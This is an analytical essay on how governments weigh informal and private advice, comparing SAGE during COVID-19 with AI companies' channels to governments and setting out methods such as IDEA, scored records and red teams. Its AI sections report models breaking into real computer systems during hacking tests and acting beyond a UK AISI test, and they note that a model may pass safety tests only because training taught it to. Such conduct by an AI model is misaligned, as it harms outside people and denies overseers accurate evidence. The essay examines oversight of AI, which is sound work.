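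The figure comes from a model by a team at Imperial College London that included Ferguson, so it isn't independent of the people who had pressed for stricter measures. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford researchers who opposed lockdowns, object that a model's output is not evidence of what would have happened. They also argue that infections were falling before the lockdown began. People who died of COVID-19 had typically caught it about three weeks earlier, so a peak in deaths on 8 April suggests that infections peaked around 18 March.

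Simon Wood, a statistician in Edinburgh, also found that infections had probably started to fall before the lockdown, while the Imperial team put the turning point after it. The date is hard to settle because the time from infection to death varies by weeks between patients. If Heneghan and Jefferson are right, the compulsory lockdown achieved less than the inquiry believes. But the voluntary measures of 16 March would have achieved more, and starting those a week earlier would also have saved many lives.

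Heneghan later became a private adviser too. On 20 September 2020, he, Sunetra Gupta and Anders Tegnell, all sceptical of lockdowns, spoke to Johnson by video, and Edmunds argued for stricter measures on the same call. The next day, SAGE recommended considering a short lockdown. Johnson resisted until 31 October, when he announced a four-week lockdown. Hallett concluded that acting in late September or early October might have shortened it or made it unnecessary. Johnson had heard both sides in September, unlike at the small meeting on 14 March. He disliked lockdowns and might have refused one anyway, so Heneghan's influence is as hard to measure as Gowers's.

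## What private channels carry between AI companies and governments

When Demis Hassabis spoke to SAGE in March 2020, he had no data on the virus that its members lacked. But in AI, a few companies hold the strongest models, the records of what went wrong in tests and the newest security findings, and government scientists can't collect that evidence themselves. They can experiment on a released model, but not on one the company still keeps to itself. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, according to a blogger's guide, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company had missed the gap for most of a year, and outsiders had no way to find it.

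### Who is in the circle

Company staff know the most because they train the models and keep the records. A few outside evaluators see some of the same information. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

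Some governments test AI models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with its usual safeguards turned off and with access to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. The incident became public through the government rather than the company, when AISI published a report on 4 August.

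Political advisers receive much of this information second-hand. In the United States, the main group is President Trump's Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI), led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and three other officials. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group adopted a charter on 15 October that gives it until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI.

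### Testing before release

In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary framework that would let the government examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Officials had used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models until 1 July, and OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor may not feel free to refuse a voluntary test.

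The public knows little about the tests. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, wrote in August that many details were confidential, and The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Someone who hears that a model went through government testing therefore can't tell what the testers looked for, what would have counted as failing, or whether anyone objected. SAGE's minutes were also secret at first, but they were released after four months.

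Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. In July the White House set up a group in which AI developers and the operators of essential services, such as hospitals and banks, tell one another about software flaws that AI has found. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) says one aim is to avoid duplicating work. Publishing a list of unfixed flaws would also help criminals. That reason for secrecy doesn't apply to the rules for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

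The American testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has also become less open. It is a small division of the Commerce Department that assesses new models. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that two former officials told the Associated Press the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI's budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has had no permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months, and his predecessor lasted only days.

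Critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that staff who are closer to the president may get more attention and money, and both could happen. The evidence for the arrangement is two anonymous accounts, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about it. But CAISSI had already stopped publishing its assessments, and by August Congress was asking why. If someone changed a finding on its way to the president, outsiders would have no earlier version to compare it with.

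### A week of warnings about encryption

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A large quantum computer could solve some of them, so governments have been moving to "post-quantum" methods based on different problems. AI may find shortcuts before such a computer is built. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its models had helped find. One was against HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and the other was against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Publishing them therefore did little harm, and other cryptographers could check the HAWK attack by running it.

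Specialists disagreed about what would come next. In October the cryptographer Matthew Green warned that AI might become far better than people at breaking codes. Schneier (2026) was more hopeful in *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis* because cryptographers tend to build in large safety margins. By late November there were rumours that AI models were close to settling P vs NP, the question of whether every problem whose answer is quick to check is also quick to solve. Others suspected AI companies of hiding dangerous results, but on 28 November *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) gave a reason to doubt that they were.

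On 30 November Anthropic released papers on a theoretical attack against some lattice-based methods, which many post-quantum systems use. Independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reported that on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged a faster move to post-quantum encryption because AI companies had privately told it of separate discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems in current use". Cook's doubt that the companies were holding something back had been reasonable, but it turned out to be wrong.

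The NSA wanted immediate action, yet on the same day it and two other offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". These messages were hard to reconcile, though both can be true because replacing encryption takes years. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to work out how serious the problem was. Cryptocurrencies fell sharply and cybersecurity shares soared.

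In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses didn't affect the American post-quantum standards, were unrelated to the lattice papers and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries, but they said they would move their own systems to the post-quantum standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned. Moving early is expensive, so this pledge is better evidence that they take the problem seriously than the rest of the statement.

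They had good reasons to withhold the methods. If most organisations need a year or more to change their encryption, publishing an attack now would expose them for that whole period. Upgrading also wouldn't protect data that had already been copied. *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (Chan, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Someone who copied a hospital's encrypted records in 2025 could use a published attack to read them in 2028, even if the hospital had upgraded in between.

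Secrecy also has limits. The day before the joint statement, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research itself. In her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), which the companies cited in their statement, she wrote that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a firm that sells encryption products, which gives her an interest in more cryptography, but the companies' own account supports her claim, since two teams working separately had found weaknesses within months.

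Goldwasser could read the lattice papers, so her view of that attack was a separate expert opinion. For the secret weaknesses, which had been discovered privately, she repeated the authorities' assessment that they posed no immediate and widespread threat. A minister who heard this from the companies, the NSA and Goldwasser might count three separate opinions, but there were at most two, and only one if the NSA had relied on what the companies told it. The NSA employs many mathematicians and may well have checked, but it hasn't published their reasoning.

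Even what the companies and the government said to each other is in dispute. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency rejected this account on 8 December. The British inquiry could settle some disagreements about March 2020 by publishing the emails, but no one has published the equivalent messages in this case.

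A company can sometimes prove that an attack works without revealing how. If it claims it can recover secret keys, for example, an outsider could generate a new key pair, give the company only the public key and check whether it returns the secret one. This test wouldn't help if the attack is still theoretical or needs more computing power than anyone has. The statement that there is no immediate threat suggests a limitation of this kind.

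### What private access can correct

People with private access sometimes find that the public account is too reassuring. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its models and lets some evaluators read a fuller version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the fuller version for METR in October 2026 (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed with Anthropic that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developers didn't intend. But after seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

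METR's reviewers also concluded that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and they gave less credit to the safeguards. Without the review, someone reading the public report might expect the next model to be about as safe and see no reason to reassess the risk each time the models improved.

Anthropic's public and private statements also differed on how much AI was speeding up its research. In public, the company said the increase was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, though a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording is a fair description of 1.97, but most readers would probably have imagined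 a lower number. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Preparing evidence for an outsider can also reveal mistakes before the outsider reads it. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. In August, staff gathering transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

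The public still had to take much of this on trust. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, a finding Dwarkesh Patel used in his November essay, but it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. When METR included models from every developer, one version of the calculation gave 1.4 instead of 1.9. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this, so readers can discount the estimate, but they can't redo the calculation.

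### Money, friendship and access

Both companies want to sell shares to the public. They need investors to believe their products are powerful and governments to believe they are safe, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes. Even an alarming disclosure can help convince investors. When OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, it was both warning of a danger and telling customers how good the model was. This doesn't make the warning false, and the companies have disclosed plenty that embarrassed them, including the four break-ins.

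Those break-ins also show how a company's account of events in which it has a stake can reach politicians. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of a test, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, notes that the company later backed away from this explanation, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed it could have handled the letter better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, blamed poor security and also two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A member of Congress who had only the letter could not have discovered the faults in the models, because the transcripts belonged to Anthropic.

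Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that even an auditor who sees every document can only give an opinion about risk. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. A model may score well on a safety test because its training taught it to pass such tests.

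The value of that opinion depends on whether the auditor would have said something different if the news had been bad. In a made-up case, a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and someone then reports that it is safe:

| Who reports | Says "safe" if it is safe | Says "safe" if it isn't | Chance it is safe, given the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| An evaluator with nothing to lose | 90% | 30% | 75% |
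| An evaluator who fears losing access | 90% | 60% | 60% |

The third evaluator may be as skilled as the second and never lie, but giving the company the benefit of the doubt a little more often would still remove most of the report's value.

METR has written that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building it shares with some of them. Gyges (2026) quotes this in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and concludes that it is not. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would disqualify an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

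In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported one of the conclusions in its February risk report, and expected the company to revise the public version. METR's October and November reviews were critical too. The terms of METR's reviews have improved. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, though it removed nothing. From that month, it gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team and gave up any veto over their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report (Akinai, 2026). Even an unused veto does harm, because readers can't tell whether the company has blocked other reviews.

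Shared assumptions are harder to detect than shared offices, because neither METR's reviewers nor the people they review can easily notice a belief that everyone around them holds. If both groups expect danger to come from a model that schemes, for example, they may pay too little attention to one that makes careless mistakes.

Political advisers also use private group chats. In April 2025 Ben Smith of Semafor reported in *The group chats that changed America* that private Signal and WhatsApp chats linked the investor Marc Andreessen, other technology leaders and political commentators. Members could set messages to disappear after as little as 30 seconds. During an argument over tariffs that month, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, complained that one group had become worthless and asked its organiser to start a new one with "just smart people", and several members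 left.

Smith's report is mostly about how these people's politics changed, and it doesn't show that a chat message altered any decision about AI. But it does show that a senior official responsible for AI was exchanging views with investors in chats that might leave no record. Journalists could at least request the Red Dawn emails, but they can't request messages that were automatically deleted. The report also illustrates how a group can lose its dissenters. If the people who disagree leave, those who remain will hear more agreement than before, though nobody has learned anything new.

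### How AI differs from the pandemic

| | COVID-19 in early 2020 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who held the evidence | Chinese officials and doctors at first, then hospitals and laboratories in many countries | A few companies and the people they admit |
| When events showed who was right | Usually within weeks | Quickly for some security flaws, perhaps never for claims that risk is low |
| Whether outsiders could repeat the calculation | Often, from published figures | Only if the company releases the data |
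| Who gained from disclosure | Almost everyone | Defenders, but sometimes attackers too |

The part of the COVID-19 pandemic that most resembled the situation with AI was the first weeks in Wuhan, when the rest of the world depended on leaks for information. That ended when the virus spread beyond China and doctors in Seattle or on a cruise ship could observe it directly. Thousands of outsiders can similarly test an AI model once a company releases it, but the training data, internal monitoring and incident records remain inside the company.

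Mistakes about the virus also became clear quickly, because two weeks of case counts would usually have shown whether cases were doubling every three days or every six. Disagreements about AI risk can take much longer to settle. If one adviser puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 10%, a year without a catastrophe has a 99% chance on the first view and a 90% chance on the second. That year therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the first adviser by only 1.1. Even if the risk never changed, it would take 12 such years to triple those odds, so both advisers could leave government without learning who was right.

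In 2020, outsiders could also repeat much of the work. Carter Mecher used public figures, and anyone who knew the doubling time could have done Gowers's arithmetic. Where private data mattered, as with NHS beds, the government already owned it. But METR's figure of 1.97 came from numbers in a private report, so a sceptical mathematician would not have the data to challenge it. The lattice papers show that AI work doesn't have to be closed to outside checking, since strangers were able to assess that attack within days.

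Near misses, such as the four break-ins, happen often enough to learn from, unlike catastrophes, and a record of them is the closest thing AI has to a case count. Emil Michael, one of the task force's leaders, is building a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks, breaches and other failures. In October the task force told companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". According to Stan, the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. Officials will therefore depend on each company to notice its own incidents, and Anthropic's first search of its transcripts missed one of the four break-ins.

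## How decision-makers can use informal networks with fewer errors

A minister who receives a private warning has to decide how far to believe it before anyone can confirm it. Suppose 2% of the possible threats a government hears about are real, and a network warns about roughly 80% of the real ones and 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 possible threats, 20 are real, and the network warns about 16 of them. It also warns about 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Only 16 of its 65 warnings are right, so a warning raises the chance that a threat is real from 2% to about 25%.

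Most of this network's alarms are false, even though it performs well. The chance that three consecutive alarms are all false is about 43%, so an official who stopped listening after three false alarms would be giving up too soon.

A second network's reaction can greatly change a decision-maker's assessment. The table assumes that the second network is as accurate as the first when it uses its own evidence.

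| What the second network does | Chance that the threat is real |
|---|---|
| Raises the alarm from its own evidence | 84% |
| Raises the alarm, but copies the first network half the time | 36% |
| Raises the alarm because the first network did | 25% |
| Checks its own evidence and raises no alarm | 6% |

A second alarm loses most of its value if it is even partly copied from the first. The last row is easy to overlook because people who investigate a rumour and find nothing seldom write to a minister about it, so an official has to ask them.

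### When to act on one alarm

A precaution is worth taking if the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance that the threat is real, exceeds its cost. If that chance is 25%, the harm must be more than four times the cost. At 2% it must be more than 50 times the cost, and at 84% only about 1.2 times.

Suppose a hospital can spend £20,000 on extra masks that would prevent £200,000 of harm in an epidemic. If the chance of an epidemic is 25%, the expected benefit is £50,000, so the hospital should buy them. If the chance is 2%, the expected benefit is £4,000, so it shouldn't. Buying makes sense when the chance is above 10%. If the hospital could resell unused masks for £15,000 after a false alarm, that threshold would fall to about 2.3%.

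Cancelling routine operations might cost £2 million and prevent £5 million of harm if the alarm is right. That isn't worth doing at a 25% probability that the alarm is right, when the expected benefit is £1.25 million, but it is at 84%, when the expected benefit is £4.2 million. The hospital should therefore buy masks on the first alarm and look for independent confirmation before cancelling operations. It can't wait long for confirmation, because the harm it can still prevent shrinks with time.

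Precautions can also be harder to reverse than they look, as American officials found with the swine flu vaccine in 1976. One remedy is to set an end date at the start. The precaution then lapses unless new evidence justifies renewing it, so nobody has to admit a mistake to end it.

The 80% and 5% in this example are invented. A real decision-maker rarely knows how accurate a network is, or whether two networks are independent.

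### Tracing opinions to their source

An official can check whether advisers' views are independent with little more than a few phone calls. The official asks each adviser what they saw or read that changed their mind, then asks the same of whoever told them, and continues until reaching an observation such as a patient, a laboratory result or a data file. The official then counts the observations instead of the advisers. On 31 December 2019, WHO heard about the Wuhan outbreak in three ways, but all three traced back to one cluster of patients.

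Tracing ideas to their sources works less well when people have forgotten where they heard them or have promised not to say. It also misses shared assumptions, so advisers with separate sources can still make the same error.

### Private estimates before discussion

A group can also keep its members' judgments independent by collecting them before anyone speaks. The best-known way to do this is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed in the 1950s. An organiser sends out a question, and each person answers anonymously. The organiser then circulates a summary of the answers and reasons, and people can revise their answers over further rounds. Because nobody knows who gave which answer, people can't defer to the most eminent member.

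IDEA is a newer version of Delphi that adds open discussion. Its name stands for its four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each person studies the question alone and writes down a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and how sure they are that the range contains the truth.
2. **Discuss.** A facilitator shows everyone the answers under code names, and people compare evidence and clear up misunderstandings.
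3. **Estimate.** Each person privately gives a second set of answers.
4. **Aggregate.** The facilitator averages them.

The group doesn't have to agree. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to choose emerging issues in biotechnology, kept scores anonymous in both rounds so that peer pressure wouldn't distort them.

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), Hemming, Walshe and colleagues tested the method with forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef. They randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups and asked them to forecast quantities such as water temperature and the number of coral-eating starfish. After discussion, six of the eight groups were more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals. Participants were also asked for ranges that would contain the truth 80% of the time. The groups' ranges did so 69% of the time before discussion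 and 77% afterwards.

Some of the gain came from catching simple mistakes. One participant forecast 60 starfish per survey tow, apparently after confusing the question with one about coral cover. During the discussion, the participant changed the answer to 0.6, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, and the most accurate participants were not among those their colleagues had recommended. Colleagues recommended men as experts twice as often as women, which may partly reflect the field's gender balance. But women's ranges contained the true value 81% of the time, compared with 61% for men's, although women's ranges were somewhat wider. A trusted circle that grows by recommendation could easily leave out some of the best forecasters.

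The test had no control group that revised its answers without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the questions a second time. It also took five weeks. Hemming and colleagues think a funded two-day workshop could replace most of that process, but even two days is a long time in a crisis.

A committee can still take the most important step in a few minutes by having members send their estimates to the secretary before the meeting. If SAGE had done this on 13 March 2020, ministers could have seen how many members expected the planned measures to fail, instead of a vague line about risk in the minutes. The committee wouldn't need many members. In the reef study, combining the estimates of all 58 people who finished worked no better than combining those of a typical group of five to nine.

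### Keeping scored records

Decision-makers can measure a network's accuracy only if someone records its warnings as they arrive. A useful entry contains the date, a claim that could turn out false, a probability, and a date for checking the claim. The record also has to include threats that the network considered and dismissed. An official can then calculate Brier scores, or simply count hits and false alarms.

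Such a record measures false alarms much better than missed threats. If a government considers 50 possible threats a year and 2% are real, it will see about 245 harmless ones in five years but only five real ones. The harmless ones are enough to distinguish a network that raises false alarms on 5% of them from one that does so on 10%, since the first would raise about 12 and the second about 25. But a network that detects 80% of real threats would have about a 33% chance of catching all five, and one that detects 60% would have about an 8% chance. A perfect record over five years is therefore some evidence that a network misses few threats, but it is far from proof.

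Organisers can avoid some of the wait by testing experts on questions whose answers the organisers already know, and giving more weight to those who do well. Hemming and colleagues cite a review of 73 studies that found that weighting people by performance can improve a group's judgments. But during COVID-19, the American modellers who did well on one set of questions did not reliably do well on the next.

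### Assigning someone to disagree

A group can ask one member, or a separate "red team", to argue that the group's conclusion is wrong. Whoever takes this role needs the same data as everyone else, enough time to write out the best opposing case, and a promise that the group will answer it in writing. Disagreeing does less damage to friendships and careers when it is part of someone's job.

People may not take an assigned critic seriously, however. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that groups produced more original ideas when a member sincerely disagreed than when someone was playing the part. If someone in the group already has doubts, as at least three people on SAGE did on 13 March 2020, it is better to make that person the critic.

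The critic also has to be free to raise options that nobody has asked for. Hallett records that John Edmunds told the UK's COVID-19 inquiry that modellers had been slow to study lockdowns in detail because they didn't know whether such measures were politically acceptable. Scotland's advisory group had more freedom. About 80% of its advice answered government requests, but it also volunteered advice eight times, on subjects such as testing.

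Hallett's first report recommended regular red teams with members from outside government and the civil service, according to the Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026). In a progress report, the UK Government (2025) promised a pilot that autumn and, by autumn 2026, a wider red-teaming service that departments could use case by case. The Government Office for Science, which also runs SAGE's secretariat, would lead it. A department that can choose whether to invite criticism is likely to do so least when it is most confident. *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* (Markson, 2025) described how the government had also avoided creating the independent preparedness body that Hallett considered her most important proposal.

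### Rapid outside review of preprints

Decision-makers can also ask outside experts to check a preprint within days. In 2020 MIT Press launched a journal for this purpose, *Rapid Reviews: COVID-19*. That September, a preprint claimed that a laboratory had made the virus, and the journal published critical reviews by several experts within weeks.

Asking people for a general impression of whether a finding is reliable seems much less useful. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2024), Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues had groups use IDEA to judge 100 claims. Other researchers repeated 29 of the studies with new data and enough participants for a fair test, and 19 of the findings held up.

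| Method | Claims judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People with research experience, after discussion | 61% |
| Beginners, mostly undergraduates, after discussion | 69% |
| A betting market's final prices | 69% |
| The market's starting prices, set by a simple statistical rule | 76% |
| Assuming that every claim would hold up | 66% |

The starting prices depended only on each study's p-value, which measures how easily chance alone could have produced the result. The prices became slightly less accurate after traders bet against one another. With 29 claims, a single claim changes accuracy by more than three percentage points, so these methods may not really differ. But the experienced reviewers did no better than someone who believed every claim, and discussion did not clearly help them.

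People did better in an earlier test, reported in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, where they judged 84% of 25 published claims correctly. Claims in new preprints may be harder to judge, or the difference may be partly luck.

The reviewers who did best during the pandemic looked for specific errors. Andrew Gelman calculated how false positives would affect the Santa Clara survey's estimate, and Jack Lawrence examined the ivermectin data file. A minister's office could likewise ask a statistician whether the numbers are consistent and a specialist whether the result is plausible. If the authors won't share their data, the office has a reason to wait before doing anything expensive.

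### How computer security shares warnings

People in computer security have spent decades building partly formal networks. In the United States, industries began setting up information sharing and analysis centres after a presidential directive in 1998. If a bank notices an attack, it can send the details to the banking centre, whose analysts remove the bank's name and warn the other members. The bank avoids embarrassment, and its competitors can block the same attack.

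Members often mark messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that tells recipients how far they may pass something on.

| Label | Who may see the message |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the people who received it |
| Amber | People who need it in the recipient's organisation and among its clients |
| Green | The wider security community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

A stricter form of amber excludes clients. The sender chooses the label, and anyone who wants to share the message more widely has to ask the sender. The system depends on trust, but members who break the rules may stop receiving warnings. The labels don't indicate whether a message is true, and removing the victim's name makes the message harder to trace. A company that gets the same warning from two centres may think that two banks have been attacked. Medical or AI networks that adopted the labels would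 need to add how confident the sender is and a way to recognise repeated reports.

Coordinated disclosure applies similar rules to software flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, and they agree on a date for publication, often 90 days later. The company prepares a fix, and the researcher then publishes the details. Without a deadline, the company could keep an embarrassing flaw secret indefinitely.

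In 2008, the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that computers use to look up web addresses. He told a small group of engineers, and several large companies secretly prepared fixes and released them together on 8 July. The details leaked on 21 July, before he had planned to present them, but the secrecy still gave users 13 days to protect themselves, instead of the intended month or so.

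People can share more information without learning more. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) studied the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a network of more than 4,000 volunteers who collected the addresses of malicious websites. It was the largest recorded volunteer network of its kind, but it mostly gathered warnings that the security industry had already produced.

The coalition's addresses were more often new when they related to COVID-19, the subject it had set out to cover. *Helping hands* reports that existing detection systems had already flagged 58.4% of all the addresses on the coalition's list, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. However, the COVID-19 addresses made up at most 3.6% of the list, so a list of 10,000 addresses would have included at most about 270 that were both new and related to the pandemic. Strict checking had kept false alarms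 low, but it had also shifted the list towards ordinary fraud that other systems could already catch. The figures don't show how many attacks the coalition prevented, and a network of paying members might do better or worse.

### Changes to SAGE

Hallett's second report recommended changes to how SAGE recruits members and publishes its advice. In its response of 25 March 2026, the UK Government (2026) broadly agreed but committed to less than she had asked for.

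| Inquiry's recommendation | Government's response |
|---|---|
| Keep a register of experts and refresh it through regular open calls | It already has a register and will revise how it selects experts during 2026, but open calls are a "longer-term ambition" |
| Invite representatives of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland from the start | Their chief scientific advisers will be able to observe from the outset |
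| Publish technical advice and minutes as early as possible, unless there is a good reason not to | It will publish SAGE's papers "as and when appropriate" |
| Give participants clear terms, pay for long commitments, and security advice | It will update its terms by 2027 and write guidance on compensating employers |

The open calls matter most for SAGE's independence. Leon Danon, a modeller who advised the government, told the inquiry that two London universities had dominated its modelling group and that this had made the advice less robust. An open call would let scientists unknown to officials put their names forward, but it would help little if officials kept choosing people they already knew.

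The government worries that sorting thousands of applications would take too many staff, and that a huge register would be hard to use in an emergency. Those concerns are reasonable, but the government could start with the subjects where it has the fewest experts, an option it says it will explore. SAGE could also benefit without becoming large, by reserving a few seats at each meeting for people from the register who have not worked with the other members.

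The government kept a broad exception that would let ministers withhold advice if publishing it could have "unintended or harmful outcomes", taking public opinion into account. Hallett had listed narrower reasons, such as national security and personal safety. Ministers could use the government's wording to hide advice just because it was embarrassing.

SAGE, the UK government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, could make its minutes more informative by recording one main conclusion, the group's confidence in it, and the best reason anyone gave for disagreeing. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who advised the government, complained that leaving out minority views narrowed the choices ministers saw. Jonathan Van-Tam, then England's deputy chief medical officer, defended giving ministers a single agreed view. Minutes in this form could satisfy both men. Chris Whitty told the UK Covid-19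 Inquiry that SAGE should have stated its confidence more consistently from the beginning.

### Preparing channels for an AI crisis

Governments have less time-tested machinery for AI. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper, argue that rivalry between the United States and China makes strong global rules unlikely until a crisis forces countries to act. They want governments and companies to prepare for that moment with:

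- regular exchanges between technical experts in different countries, so that they already know one another when something goes wrong
- private lines between decision-makers, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis
- emergency channels through which AI companies can report failures to governments
- draft agreements and danger thresholds that countries can adopt quickly

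They also want national AI safety and security institutes to have a formal role in responding to a crisis. Some exchanges already exist, such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought together scientists from countries including the United States and China since 2023. These scientists have agreed on some dangers.

The evidence for these proposals comes from other fields. Wilkinson and colleagues studied the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry attack and COVID-19, and concluded that governments respond best when they can use existing institutions and contacts. Three crises are too few to show which preparations helped. Even so, it makes sense for experts to start talking regularly before an emergency, because doing so costs little and they can't build trust in the first hours.

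Information passed through a back-channel can still be false. If the British institute passes a company's report on to its American counterpart, staff at each should say whether they have tested the model themselves, so that officials don't count one report as two. Diplomats want back-channels kept from public scrutiny, but they could still keep sealed records for a later inquiry to open.

### Whether formal rules would spoil the networks

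The main objection to all these methods is that informal networks are useful because they have few rules. Members of the Red Dawn chain could guess, joke and change their minds within an hour. If each message had needed a probability and a source, some members would probably have written less, and Mecher might have waited for better data before raising the alarm.

Some formal procedures add little delay. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SAGE's modelling group, estimated that reaching an agreed view took "at most two calendar days". If cases double every three days, they grow by about 60% in that time. That growth is serious, but the delay may be worthwhile for advice that several disciplines have checked. Five weeks, as in the reef study, would be far too long, because cases that double every four days would multiply more than 400-fold.

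The loss of candour is harder to measure. People who expect journalists to read their emails may move to disappearing messages. Many SAGE members suffered abuse after the government named them, and Whitty warned that some of the best scientists might refuse to advise if doing so put their families at risk. Publishing the reasoning promptly and the names later, or only with permission, would avoid some of that harm, though outsiders would find it harder to spot conflicts of interest.

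A better compromise is to apply most of the rules to the people who receive advice. Doctors and engineers could keep writing to one another freely. When one of their warnings reached a minister, an official would record what it claimed, how sure the sender was and where the evidence came from, then ask someone unconnected to the sender to check it. That would take perhaps an hour. In March 2020, Boris Johnson would have learned from such a note that the Warner brothers' case relied on figures the government already had, so he could have asked his official advisers to check it that afternoon.
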